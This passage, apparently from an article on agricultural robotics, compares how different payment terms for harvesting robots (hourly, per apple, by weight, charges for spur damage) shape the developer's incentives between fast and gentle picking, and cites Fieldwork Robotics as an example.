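| $0.08 per sound apple, minus $0.20 per downgraded apple | $37.44 | $33.48 |
| The same, minus $0.20 per damaged spur | $8.64 | $28.98 |

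Hourly payment rewards a developer whose robot rarely breaks down. Apart from the hope of a renewed contract, it gives the developer no direct reason to make the robot pick faster or more gently.

Payment per apple rewards speed. It also rewards skipping difficult fruit, which leaves the grower's crew with the slowest part of the job. A contract could prevent this by requiring the robot to pick a minimum share of the ripe fruit.

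Paying the developer only for sound apples does little to favor the gentler robot. A downgraded apple earns nothing, but it took only five seconds to pick, so the fast robot still earns 47 percent more. A grower with time to spare wants the most value from each apple, while the developer wants the most income per hour, because a robot that finishes early can move on to the next farm. In this example, only a charge for spur damage makes the gentler robot more profitable for the developer.

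Payment by accepted weight has the same weakness and also gives the developer a reason to pick the largest fruit first. Some bruises appear only after the robot has left, so the grower would need to hold back part of the payment until the packer has graded the fruit. The developer could ask for a hand-picked sample from the same rows as a baseline, to help distinguish damage caused by the robot from other damage. Charging for damaged spurs would be harder, because someone would have to inspect the branches.

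People respond to payment terms in the same way. Charlton and colleagues report that crews on piecework avoid the moving platforms that would replace ladders, because the slowest picker sets the pace and faster pickers lose income.

Fieldwork Robotics, a British company with a raspberry-picking robot, was offering harvesting as a service in 2021. Its then chief executive, Rui Andres, considered quality and cost per kilo more important than speed alone, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *Robotic ‘harvesting as a service’ proves cost-effective in trials by fieldwork robotics* (2021). This priority makes sense for soft fruit, but a contract that paid per kilo picked would not by itself enforce it. By April 2026 the company was preparing to move to commercial trials. Cost, uptime and ownership are expected to decide its success there, according to AgNavigator's *Fieldwork Robotics raises £3m to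 take autonomous harvesting from pilot plots* (2026).

Who owns the robot affects who has a reason to slow it down. A grower who buys the robot bears the cost of every bruise and broken spur and can choose the speed accordingly. A developer that keeps the robot and charges by the fruit bears only the costs specified in the contract. The developer also loses income whenever the robot stops for a person, so no contract should let the developer change the safety settings.
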